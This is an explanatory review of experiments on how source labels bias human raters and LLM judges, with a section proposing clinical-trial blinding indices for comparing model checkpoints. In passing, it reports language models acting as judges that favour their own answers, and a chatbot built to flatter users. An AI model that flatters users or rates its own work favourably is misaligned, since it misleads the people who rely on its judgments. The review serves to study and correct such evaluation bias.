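Most label experiments compare the labels "human" and "AI". *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) collected 16,200 judgments from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker compared a human-written text with a version by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1 8B. Each pair was a Wikipedia introduction and a rephrasing of it, two summaries of a news article, or two persuasive texts on the same topic. Some workers saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels.

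Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, used the same three conditions for literary writing. In *Exercises in Style*, the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. The researchers took 30 of these pieces in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people which version better matched the named style, such as Cockney or a sonnet. The study never mentioned AI to participants in the unlabelled group.

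The table gives the share of choices that went to the text a human actually wrote. The last row is from Haverals and Martin, and the others are from Zhu and colleagues.

| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Gap between correct and swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33.2 points |
| Summary | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37.3 points |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32.1 points |
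| Matching a literary style | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 13.7 points |

In every row, labelling a text "human" made raters prefer it more often, whether or not the label was true. Zhu and colleagues describe the preference for text labelled human as "over 30%", which is a relative increase. The rise from 48.8% to 64.8% is 16 percentage points, or about a third of 48.8.

Half of each gap equals *q* × *d*, which is 16 to 19 points for Zhu and colleagues and about 7 for Haverals and Martin. The assumed value of 10 lies between them. If raters comparing two language models had beliefs this strong and guessed the source correctly in 70% of pairs, the bias would be 2.7 to 7.5 points instead of 4.

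The two studies probably found effects of different sizes partly because of who took part. Zhu and colleagues accepted workers with an approval rate of just over 80%, on a platform where many people seem to use chatbots to do their tasks. Because the label is the quickest difference to spot, a hurried worker could pick the text marked "human" after barely reading either one. The team discarded responses that took less than 20 seconds, which would catch only the most careless workers. Haverals and Martin included two attention checks. Their "human" label also named Queneau, which should have made it more attractive, so its wording can't explain why their effect was smaller. In their study, the same labels influenced language models even more than people.

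Careful readers also use labels. Eye-tracking in *Label Effects* (2026) showed that people relied heavily on the source label as a shortcut when judging whether content was trustworthy.

### The same medical advice from three sources

Labels also change ratings when each rater sees only one of them. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) ran two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Participants read replies to four medical questions, on topics such as quitting smoking and acid reflux. ChatGPT drafted every reply and a physician corrected it. A third of the participants read that a physician wrote the replies, a third that an AI chatbot did, and the rest that the two worked together.

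In the first experiment, people who saw the physician label rated the replies as more empathetic than people who saw the AI label did. The difference between the two groups' averages was 0.27 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the physician group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. The effect on perceived reliability was similar (*d* = 0.28). Replies labeled as joint work were rated no higher than replies labeled as AI.

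Ratings of how easy the replies were to understand did not change. Readers can check that directly, but judging a stranger's empathy from a few sentences takes much more guesswork. When raters compare language models, a belief about the source would probably influence their response to a question such as "Which answer is more helpful?" more than their response to "Which answer is easier to read?"

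The second experiment, with a sample representative of the UK population, found the same pattern. Participants were also less willing to follow the advice when they believed AI was involved. But when offered a link to the service that had supposedly produced the replies, 18.5% of the AI group saved it, close to the 19.3% in the physician group.

Reis and colleagues had no group without a label, so their results can't show whether "AI" lowered the ratings or "physician" raised them. They also excluded 137 people from the second experiment, a tenth of those who finished, for naming the wrong source at the end. Some of these people probably never noticed the label, and including them would have reduced the measured effect.

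### When the text matters more than the label

A label can change ratings without reversing the overall preference. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025), 846 people compared human and model answers to popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow. Participants who knew the sources had about 12% higher odds of choosing the human answer, which means they chose it less than 3 percentage points more often. Most of them still preferred the model's answers, which were usually longer.

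Even that small shift is uncertain because the paper clusters its standard errors by participants' gender, which gives far fewer clusters than the method needs. But the effect is in the same direction as in the other experiments.

The effects of the text and the label can also oppose each other. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) summarizes an earlier experiment in which people described a difficult situation and received a sympathetic reply. The researchers varied both the true author and the label. Replies written by AI got higher ratings than those written by people, but replies labelled as human got higher ratings than those labelled as AI.

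In their own studies, Wenger and colleagues always gave the true source and let participants choose whether a person or an AI would reply. Participants chose a person more often, but rated the replies higher when they chose the AI. People who choose an AI may like AI more than others do, which could explain some of the difference. Still, raters can expect less of a source and rate its text higher. If preference training greatly improves a model's answers, a bias against the trained model might shrink the measured benefit without reversing it.

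### One model, three descriptions

Raters who compare two versions of a language model know that a machine wrote both answers, but the belief that one version is stronger might bias them. Morabito and colleagues tested this by changing how they described a model while participants used it.

The 162 participants each used one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4. They first read a page that gave a model's name, release year, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of the participants, the page described the model they were about to use. Another third were "oversold", meaning the page described a stronger model from the same family. The rest were "undersold" and read about a weaker one, so a participant using GPT-5 might have believed it was GPT-3.5.

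Before anyone had used a model, the groups already differed in how intelligent, useful and easy to use they expected it to be.

| Description | Intelligence (1–7) | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 5.46 | 4.21 |
| Matched | 5.33 | 4.05 |
| Undersold | 4.79 | 3.96 |

The difference in expected intelligence between the oversold and undersold groups has an effect size of 0.66, more than twice that of the medical labels. Most of it came from underselling. The undersold group was 0.53 standard deviations below the matched group, while the oversold group was only 0.12 above it, which could easily be chance.

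Participants had seen only the page when they gave these first ratings, so nothing else about the model could have influenced them. The oversold group's pages were as far above the matched group's average as the undersold group's were below it, but the weaker descriptions had a much larger effect. Participants may have already thought any GPT or Claude model was highly intelligent, so a flattering description added little. If raters of a preference-trained model have the same attitude, recognizing the older version could lower its ratings more than recognizing the newer version raises its ratings.

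### What remained after use

Participants then worked with the model for at least five minutes on each of three tasks: trying to recreate a picture, drafting a message to an employer, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Afterwards the undersold group rated the model higher than before and the oversold group rated it lower, so the gap narrowed but did not close. Morabito and colleagues tested the change in ratings, but they report no significance test for the remaining gap.

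The groups also differed in the models they had actually used. Participants could not be oversold on the strongest model or undersold on the weakest, so the undersold group had stronger models on average. This probably explains part of the rise in their ratings. It also makes the remaining gap more striking, because the oversold group still had a higher opinion of its models even though they were weaker.

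The descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, as graded by GPT-5. Its scores rose with the true strength of the model (a standardized coefficient of 0.44) but not significantly with the description (0.14). The grading was noisy, so a small effect could have gone undetected. On a sample of the work, GPT-5's scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.3, roughly the same as the human raters' correlation with one another.

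Participants who produced better work did not raise their opinion of the model more than the others did. Participants' opinions rose when the model had met their expectations and when they had become more confident working with it. These are correlations, and asking whether the model met expectations overlaps with asking whether the participant's impression of it changed. Even so, the ratings apparently contained little information about quality, although quality did differ between the models.

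Raters in a pairwise comparison may spend a minute on two answers instead of 15 minutes with one model, so they have less time to correct a mistaken expectation. But reading the answers side by side makes differences in quality easier to see. The experiment doesn't show which effect matters more.

The descriptions influenced frequent chatbot users about as much as other participants, as far as a sample this size can show, so professional annotators may be influenced too. However, the background questions covered chatbots in general, not participants' existing opinions of GPT-3.5 or Claude 4.

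### Expectations that change the conversation

People's beliefs about the model might also affect what they type. On the task with initials, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, while undersold participants wrote longer ones and built more on the model's suggestions. The oversold group's final phrases were about twice as close to the model's wording.

In an evaluation where raters write their own prompts, expectations could then alter the answers as well as the ratings. But the oversold participants also had weaker models on average, and sending one short request after another is a natural response to poor answers. Comparing the groups doesn't separate these explanations. Having raters judge stored answers to fixed prompts avoids the problem, because they can't affect the text.

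*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) also presented one model, GPT-4o mini, as two versions of an invented model, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Of the 173 participants who also saw an energy rating for each version, 68 chose the more efficient three-star version. They later reported lower satisfaction than those who chose the five-star version (median 5.33 against 6.00) and lower quality (5.00 against 5.33). Participants chose their version instead of being assigned one at random, so those who chose the more efficient one may have been less enthusiastic about AI to begin with.

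### Descriptions that leave ratings unchanged

Research on AI placebos tests whether people do better, or think they do, when they wrongly believe that an AI is helping them. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solved word puzzles. Some read that an AI was adjusting the difficulty using video from their webcam, although no such system existed. They rated their performance higher than people without the supposed help did, but their error rates did not differ significantly. The descriptions of GPT and Claude likewise affected opinions but not measured results.

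Sometimes a description fails to create the intended expectation. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), researchers told participants that an AI would either improve or worsen their performance on a task of telling letters apart, though no AI was present. Participants expected to do well whichever description they received, and a second study confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, participants who received the underselling description did lower their expectations, perhaps because an old model's name and low scores are more convincing than a general warning.

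A label can also raise expectations without affecting later ratings. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 people click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. In two of three rounds, the researchers claimed that AI was assisting the mouse, using a fake hand sensor in one of them. Expected performance was 3.61 on a 7-point scale for the plain mouse and 5.57 and 5.64 for the supposed AI versions. The rounds did not differ reliably in perceived effort, perceived usability, or clicking speed and accuracy.

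Each click either hit or missed the target, so participants got constant evidence about how the mouse was working. Raters checking answers to arithmetic problems have similar evidence, unlike raters choosing the better poem. The sample was also too small to detect modest effects reliably, so the study could easily have missed one of the size that Reis and colleagues found. In interviews, many participants described the supposed AI mouse as smoother or faster, though their questionnaire scores showed no such benefit.

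Labels also have little effect when they give people no new information. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a personal conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation that read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The banner had no detectable effect on any measure compared with no banner, and every difference in perceptions of the chatbot was below 0.08 standard deviations. Most participants presumably knew already that they were talking to an AI. For the same reason, printing a model's name above its answers would have little effect on a rater who had already recognized the model.

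### The direction of the bias

The same label can raise or lower a rating, depending on which label it is compared with. "AI" lowered ratings compared with "physician", but von Felten and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people judged the same system to be more complex and competent when it was labeled "AI" than when it was labeled "computer". A strong model's name raises expectations compared with a weak model's, even if the same person would prefer a human to either.

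If raters know that machines wrote both answers, a general dislike of AI should lower both ratings about equally and have little effect on the comparison. But a rater who dislikes machine text and mistakes a base model's answer for human writing would mark down only the preference-trained model. This could happen if the base model mentions somebody's mother and her week-old beans while the preference-trained model gives a bulleted list that looks like AI. Juzek and Ward suspected something similar when participants avoided abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence.

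Another rater may take the same bulleted list as a sign of the latest and best model and favour the answer for that reason. Both raters have recognized the preference-trained answer but are biased in opposite directions.

The earlier formula can allow for this. Let *q*₊ be the share of raters who expect the preference-trained model to be better, and *q*₋ the share who expect it to be worse. If each group shifts its votes by *d* points, the preference-trained model's win rate changes by (2*p* − 1) × (*q*₊ − *q*₋) × *d*, where *p* is again the share of correct guesses. With 70% correct guesses, a shift of 20 points, half the raters in favour and 30% against, the model gains 1.6 points, compared with 4 if no raters were against it. If the two groups are the same size, the average bias is zero even if most raters are biased.

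A small average bias can therefore come from raters who ignore the source or from raters whose biases for and against it mostly cancel out. The two cases look alike until the mix of raters changes. For example, software engineers and novelists might produce different win rates in the same comparison because they have different opinions of chatbots.

The direction of the bias may also depend on the question. People tend to rate a model's intelligence in line with its reputation, but they also expect more of a famous model, which can lower its rating for meeting expectations. On the task with initials, undersold participants rated the model 2.37 out of 3 for meeting expectations, compared with 2.06 for oversold participants. The undersold participants had stronger models, which may account for some of that difference, but a satisfaction survey and a pairwise vote could still be biased in opposite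 directions for the same model and raters.

### Labels about training

No published experiment appears to have tested how people rate the same answer with and without a label such as "aligned", "safety-trained" or "trained on human feedback", or to have labelled answers as coming from before or after preference training. The direction of the bias is therefore unknown, even for raters who recognize a preference-trained model every time. The GPT and Claude descriptions are the nearest substitute, but all six models were finished assistants, and they differed in age, size and much else besides preference training.

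Two experiments used labels that come closer to describing the results of training. Ibrahim and colleagues showed some participants a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong". Preference training can encourage this kind of flattery because people tend to prefer it. The banner lowered trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, but did not reliably change how strongly participants believed they had been in the right. However, the chatbot flattered people because of hidden instructions, and the banner did not mention training, so the result only suggests that naming a flaw makes people trust a model slightly less.

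Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested both favourable and unfavourable labels. A hundred people judged fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some of which carried a trustworthiness grade coloured like a traffic light. Higher grades led to more trust and a stronger intention to use the product. A "safety-trained" label might similarly raise a model's ratings, but people who associate safety training with refusals and lectures could take it as a warning.

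Pfeuffer's participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a middle grade. When they had no information, they assumed the product was average. Raters in a blinded comparison may do the same, so they may still have expectations when the names are removed.

Morabito and colleagues recommend measuring raters' expectations. A developer who did this would have to ask raters what they think preference training does to a model, and many may have no opinion.

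## Language models as judges, with and without the author's name

An LLM judge is a language model that rates or ranks answers in place of a person. LLM judges now do much of the rating in comparisons of language models, largely because they cost less than human raters. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 for two models to score 2,000 answers and estimated that human annotators would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

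LLM judges are also convenient for studying blinding because a language model normally starts each request with no memory of the last one. Researchers can therefore show the same judge the same answer with the true author's name, a false name, or no name. A person can't judge an answer afresh after reading it under one heading, so the label experiments with people mostly had to show different headings to different groups.

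### Eight judges ranking their own answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight models answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians and then judged the answers. Each judge saw the eight answers to a question in random order without the models' names, scored them on five criteria, and ranked them from best to worst. The researchers instructed the judges not to infer which model had written an answer.

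The team measured self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, by taking each answer's average rank from the seven other judges and subtracting the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others place an answer fourth on average and its author places it second, the bias is +2 positions. Every judge ranks the same answer, so a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes well.

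All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average. For 200 of the questions, the team repeated the ranking with each answer labelled with its model's name.

| Judge | Bias with names hidden | Bias with names shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.98 | +2.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.26 | +2.17 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.23 | +1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.98 | +0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.78 | +0.54 |
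| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.76 | +0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.71 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.22 | +0.16 |
| All judges | +1.240 | +1.15 |

Showing the names reduced the judges' average bias towards themselves by 0.094 positions (confidence interval 0.040 to 0.148), or about 8%. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. The bias was 1.26 without them, on a sample of 100 questions.

Noise could explain part of the result. A judge that ranked partly at random would pull answers toward the middle of the list, raising those that other judges put near the bottom. This alone may explain the result for Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers had an average rank of about 7 out of 8. It can't explain the bias of Claude Opus 5, whose answers had an average rank of 1.9, because noise would have pushed them down.

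The measure doesn't show which judge is right. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own answers nearly three places higher than the other judges do, possibly because it has relevant information that they lack. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the team published.

### Why the names may have changed so little

Ansari and colleagues' measure can't detect the effect of a reputation that all the judges share. If the name "Claude Opus 5" moved an answer up one place with every judge, the rank from Opus and the average rank from the others would both improve by one, and the difference between them would stay the same. The small change of 0.094 therefore shows that names had little effect on self-preference, but it doesn't show whether names changed the rankings in general.

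A name can increase self-preference only if the judge identifies it as its own. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that some models don't do this when accessed through the API, without the system prompt that normally introduces the model. They asked GPT-4o to assign either "GPT" or "Gemini" to each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. Through the API, its answers favoured GPT 52.7% of the time, close to chance. The figure rose to 94.3% when they added a line stating that the model was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when the line stated that it was Gemini.

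Matching words is very different from grading medical answers, and newer models may identify themselves by name more accurately. Still, a judge that can't identify itself as GPT-5.6 Sol would not recognize an answer as its own from seeing that name above it.

### Labels that moved the scores

Other experiments found much larger effects of labels. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write short blog posts on the same ten titles. Each model then chose the best post for each title, with no labels, true labels or false ones. Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% with true labels, and 18.5% when they were labeled "Gemini". Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without labels and only 11.3% with true labels. The label "Claude" helped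 a post with all three judges, and the label "Gemini" hurt it. Ansari and colleagues' measure cancels out this kind of shared reputation.

The votes moved by up to 50 percentage points, but ratings of the same posts on separate qualities moved by at most 12. A small bias can reverse a choice between two nearly equal posts, so votes may make the effect of a label look larger than it is. The study used only 30 posts.

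Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used no brand names. Ten models each picked 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then judged the selections on a 7-point scale. The selections contained no prose, so a judge could not respond to its own style, but the choices still differed by model. A simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

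Without labels, self-preference disappeared. After the team adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the judges scored their own selections only 0.003 points higher than others. The team then showed the judges selections of matched quality labeled "your own selection" or "another language model". The first label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the second, regardless of who had actually made the selection. In a repeat with research proposals, the effect on the overall score was smaller, about 0.2 points out of 10, and the label "your own" lowered scores for feasibility.

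A model can also judge a text more harshly when told that it wrote the text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on political and social topics. Without a source, average agreement was above 90%. Agreement fell in three of the four models when the team told each model that it had written the statements, and in all four when the team attributed them to "a person from China". DeepSeek's model agreed 85% with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China".

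These results can mostly be reconciled. In the medical study, judges ranked their own answers more than one position too high even without names, so adding names could make little difference. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, the judges showed no such preference until the work was labeled. The label also directly identified the judge's own work, whereas a brand name does so only if the judge knows its own name.

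The task matters too, as it did in the experiments with people, because it is harder to check whether a list of story ingredients is promising than whether a claim about a drug is true. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, reported that naming the author hardly changed scores on factual questions but changed them more on political ones, although they used only 58 questions and did not correct for the many tests they ran. Germani and Spitale measured agreement with opinions, not quality, and a model with a fixed position on Taiwan may apply that position more strictly to a statement attributed to itself.

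### Recognition or resemblance

The bias that remains when names are hidden has at least two possible explanations. A judge may recognize its own answer and favour it for that reason, or it may prefer answers that resemble what it would have written, in style or content, without identifying the author. A similar question arises with human raters when a style they like also reveals the source.

Some of the apparent self-preference needs neither explanation. A judge that got a question wrong often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so it picks its own wrong answer about half the time. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated such comparisons, replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference remained, although neither answer was the judge's own.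 In news summarization, where earlier work had linked self-preference to recognition, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than it favoured other models' inferior summaries. Some larger models kept a real bias. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4% of its vote, 23 points more than it gave the substitutes.

The main evidence for recognition comes from *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025), which asked judges to compare two answers about a long text and, separately, to say which answer they had written. When the judge's own answer was wrong, its preference and its authorship choice had a correlation of 0.63. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms lowered both recognition and self-preference, and such replacements affected a judge's view of its own answers more than its view of other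 models' answers.

But the correlation between self-recognition and self-preference doesn't show which causes the other. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models that had to identify their own answer picked the one they thought best. Swapping words also makes an answer less like what the judge would have written, so a preference for similar text would explain the result equally well.

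Mahbub and Feng then had the judge rewrite the rival's answer in its own style. They expected the bias to shrink, but recognition and self-preference both rose. They concluded that without a difference in style, the judge chose the answer it agreed with and identified that one as its own. Such agreement could explain much of the bias in the medical study, since a model that recommends a treatment when answering will probably approve of the same treatment when judging.

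Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, used the same judges and texts to measure both bias when the author's name was hidden and the effect of author labels. Three models wrote 90 texts and scored all of them from 0 to 10, with filenames that named a person, an AI system or no author.

| Judge | Bias toward its own family's texts, no author named | Gain on those texts from its own label instead of a rival's |
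|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

Crediting Sol's own texts to Claude or Gemini in the filename made almost no difference to the scores Sol gave them. If Sol favoured those texts because it recognized them as its own, the scores should have dropped. Sol may have given the prose more weight than the filename, but filenames had some effect, since it scored texts about 0.11 points lower when the filename named an AI system instead of a person. For Sol at least, resemblance is a better explanation than recognition. Recognition could partly explain Argon's results. Sonnet scored its own family's texts lower, which neither explanation predicts in its simple form.

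Models' ability to name their own texts has also changed quickly. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked which of ten models had written a text did little better than chance. A year later, Desai and colleagues found that the strongest models could nearly always identify the company behind a text written by a model from one of the three largest developers. Recognition may therefore explain more of the bias in future judges than it did in these experiments.

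### When the judge comes from the same training run

A model can show that it recognizes a text without stating who wrote it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how confidently a model predicts each next word while reading an answer. Large assistants were more confident when reading their own answers than when reading other models' answers, but base models were not.

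The team followed this difference through the training stages of OLMo 3 32B. The base model had essentially none. After SFT, it appeared only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation. After DPO, it also appeared in the user's part, and later reinforcement learning widened it. A judge usually reads the answers it compares in the user's part, so preference training may be when a model acting as a judge starts to respond to its own text. G. and Lindsey did not ask the models to rate anything, so whether this confidence raises a score is unknown.

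Judges can also favour models related to them. In the medical study, judges ranked the answers from their own company's two models 1.27 positions higher than judges from other companies did, although that figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that also read images, and Qwen-based judges favoured other Qwen-based models in nine of 12 pairings. If a developer uses its finished assistant to compare checkpoints from before and after preference training, the result may therefore favour the later checkpoint, because it writes more like the assistant. None of these studies tested this case. A judge from an unrelated company would be safer, unless the judge or the model being judged had learned from the other's output.

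### What carries over to human raters

LLM judges' self-preference doesn't carry over directly to human raters, who wrote neither answer. Labels sway both, but by different amounts. Haverals and Martin gave 13 language models the same literary comparisons as their human participants. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The gap between correct and swapped labels was 34.3 points for the models and 13.7 for people. A developer who used LLM judges to estimate how strongly a label sways human raters would therefore have overestimated the effect by a factor of 2.5. The models' bias was about the same when the labels were "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it.

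Models and people can also differ when they aren't told who wrote a text. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave student and AI essays nearly the same average scores, 66.2 and 66.4. AI markers scored the AI essays lower than the student essays in almost every condition.

The medical study applies to people in one respect, since both human and model raters can stay biased when names are hidden. But human annotators can get better at recognizing a style with practice, so blinding that works in the first hour may fail by the end of the week. A model judge that starts afresh with each request doesn't improve in this way.

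## Measuring whether blinding held: indices from clinical trials

Raters differ in how well they recognize a model, and they can improve during a study, so a developer can't tell from other people's experiments whether the blinding in a new comparison worked. Clinical researchers ask patients or assessors to guess who received which treatment, then use the guesses to calculate a blinding index, which measures how far blinding failed. The calculation needs only counts of guesses, so it also works for answers from two versions of a language model.

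### The guess question

In a hypothetical study, raters read 400 unlabelled answers one at a time, half from a base model and half from its preference-trained version. For each answer, they guess the source, choosing "trained", "untrained" or "don't know". A table of their guesses has a row for each model and a column for each choice.

| True source | Guessed "trained" | Guessed "untrained" | "Don't know" | Total |
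|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained model | 130 | 30 | 40 | 200 |
| Base model | 60 | 90 | 50 | 200 |

The raters made 310 definite guesses and got 220 (71%) right. That percentage excludes the 90 answers on which they had no opinion. It also combines two different accuracy rates, 81% for the trained model's answers and 60% for the base model's.

### Three indices for one table

*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) compares three indices that trial statisticians use to summarize such a table. Bang's index, from 2004, gives a separate value for each arm, or treatment group. Here the arms are the two sets of answers.

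Bang's index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all answers in the arm

The index is (130 − 30) / 200 = 0.50 for the preference-trained answers and (90 − 60) / 200 = 0.15 for the base answers. It is 1 if every guess is right, −1 if every guess is wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance. Raters would score 0.50 if they recognized half the answers and guessed at random or chose "don't know" for the rest. In a 2014 French study, renowned soloists tried to tell new violins from old ones. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues calculated that the soloists scored −0.09 on the new violins and 0.14 on the old, so even experts could hardly tell which was which.

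James's index, from 1996, gives one value for the whole study, and a higher value means better blinding. It weights a correct guess 0, an incorrect guess 0.5 and a "don't know" 1.

James's index = [1 + P_D + (1 − P_D) × (P_O − P_E) / P_E] / 2

- **P_D** is the share of "don't know" responses, here 90 / 400 = 0.225.
- **P_O** is the share of definite guesses that were wrong, multiplied by the weight of 0.5. Here it is 0.5 × 90 / 310 = 0.145.
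- **P_E** is the value P_O would have if the guesses had nothing to do with the true source. Of the definite guesses, 61.3% were "trained" and 48.4% concerned base answers, so chance alone would make 61.3% × 48.4% = 29.7% of them wrong in that way. Wrong guesses of "untrained" add 38.7% × 51.6% = 20.0%. Half of the total is 0.248.

The fraction (0.145 − 0.248) / 0.248 is −0.415, so the index is [1 + 0.225 + 0.775 × (−0.415)] / 2 = 0.45.

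With two arms, the weight of 0.5 in both P_O and P_E cancels out, and the formula reduces to P_D + (1 − P_D) × *w* / 2, where *w* is the number of wrong guesses divided by the number expected by chance. Every "don't know" therefore counts fully as successful blinding, while a random guess counts as half.

Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) proposed a third index in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*. It compares how often people guess "trained" in each arm and leaves out "don't know" responses.

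Simple index = share of "trained" guesses for trained answers − share of "trained" guesses for base answers

In the example, this is 130 / 160 − 60 / 150 = 0.81 − 0.40 = 0.41. If a study has already offered "don't know", Petroff and colleagues recommend dividing those responses equally between the other two options, which lowers the index to 0.33 in the example. The index calculated this way always equals the average of the two Bang values.

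| | Bang's index | James's index | Simple index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every guess correct | 1 in both arms | 0 | 1 |
| Random guesses, no "don't know" | 0 in both arms | 0.5 | 0 |
| Everyone answers "don't know" | 0 in both arms | 1 | 0, if divided equally |
| Every guess wrong | −1 in both arms | 1 | −1 |
| Usual sign of successful blinding | Within 0.2 or 0.3 of zero | Above 0.5 | No cutoff yet |
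| The invented study | 0.50 and 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

All three indices indicate that raters in the invented study often recognized the source, but the indices differ on how severely this compromised blinding. James's value is only slightly below the cutoff for success. Bang's value is well above either cutoff for the trained answers and within both for the base answers.

The cutoffs are conventions, and Muñoz Laguna and colleagues advise reporting the estimate with its confidence interval instead of relying on cutoffs. For example, Sullivan, Sliwka and colleagues (2026), in *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain’s extended triple-network*, found a Bang index of 0.20 in both arms of a chiropractic trial, each with 15 patients, and concluded that blinding had succeeded. But the confidence interval ran from −0.30 to 0.70, which is consistent both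 with patients guessing at random and with patients recognizing their treatment most of the time.

### How much a "don't know" counts

People's willingness to answer "don't know" depends on who asks them and how. In a heart-rhythm trial that Petroff and colleagues were helping to run, 8 of 28 patients at one hospital gave that answer, compared with 52 of 72 at another. They attribute the difference to how staff talked with patients, and they prefer to require everyone to guess.

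How much this matters depends on the index. If the wording of the guess question in the invented study had encouraged caution, and half the raters in every group of definite guesses had chosen "don't know" instead, the indices would have changed even though the raters knew just as much.

| | Bang, trained answers | Bang, base answers | James | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
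| Cautious wording | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

James's index rises from just below the cutoff to well above it, and Bang's values halve. The simple index stays the same because it uses only definite guesses, although there are now half as many. This sensitivity to "don't know" answers is a serious weakness of James's index for evaluations of language models, where a hurried crowd worker may choose "don't know" because it is quickest.

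People who dislike guessing may skip a question that forces them to guess. As a compromise, a trial of a cholesterol drug, whose results Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, allowed "don't know" and then asked those who chose it to guess. Among patients who gave an opinion at first, 77% of those on the drug and 48% of those on placebo believed they were taking the drug. Among those who first answered "don't know", the figures were 48% and 44%. These patients had been telling the truth, and a single forced question would have mixed them with the patients who had an opinion.

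### What separate arms reveal

Raters can guess which model wrote an answer without recognizing either model's style. Suppose that in a second invented study they call every good answer "trained" and every poor one "untrained". If 160 of the 200 preference-trained answers and 140 of the 200 base answers are good, their guesses produce the lower row of this table.

| | Bang, trained answers | Bang, base answers | James | Simple |
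|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters in the first study | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Raters who call every good answer "trained" | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

James's index is the same in both studies, and the simple index shows only that the second group's guesses had little to do with the source. Bang's index for that group is positive in one arm and negative in the other, which means that the raters said "trained" most of the time, whichever model had written the answer.

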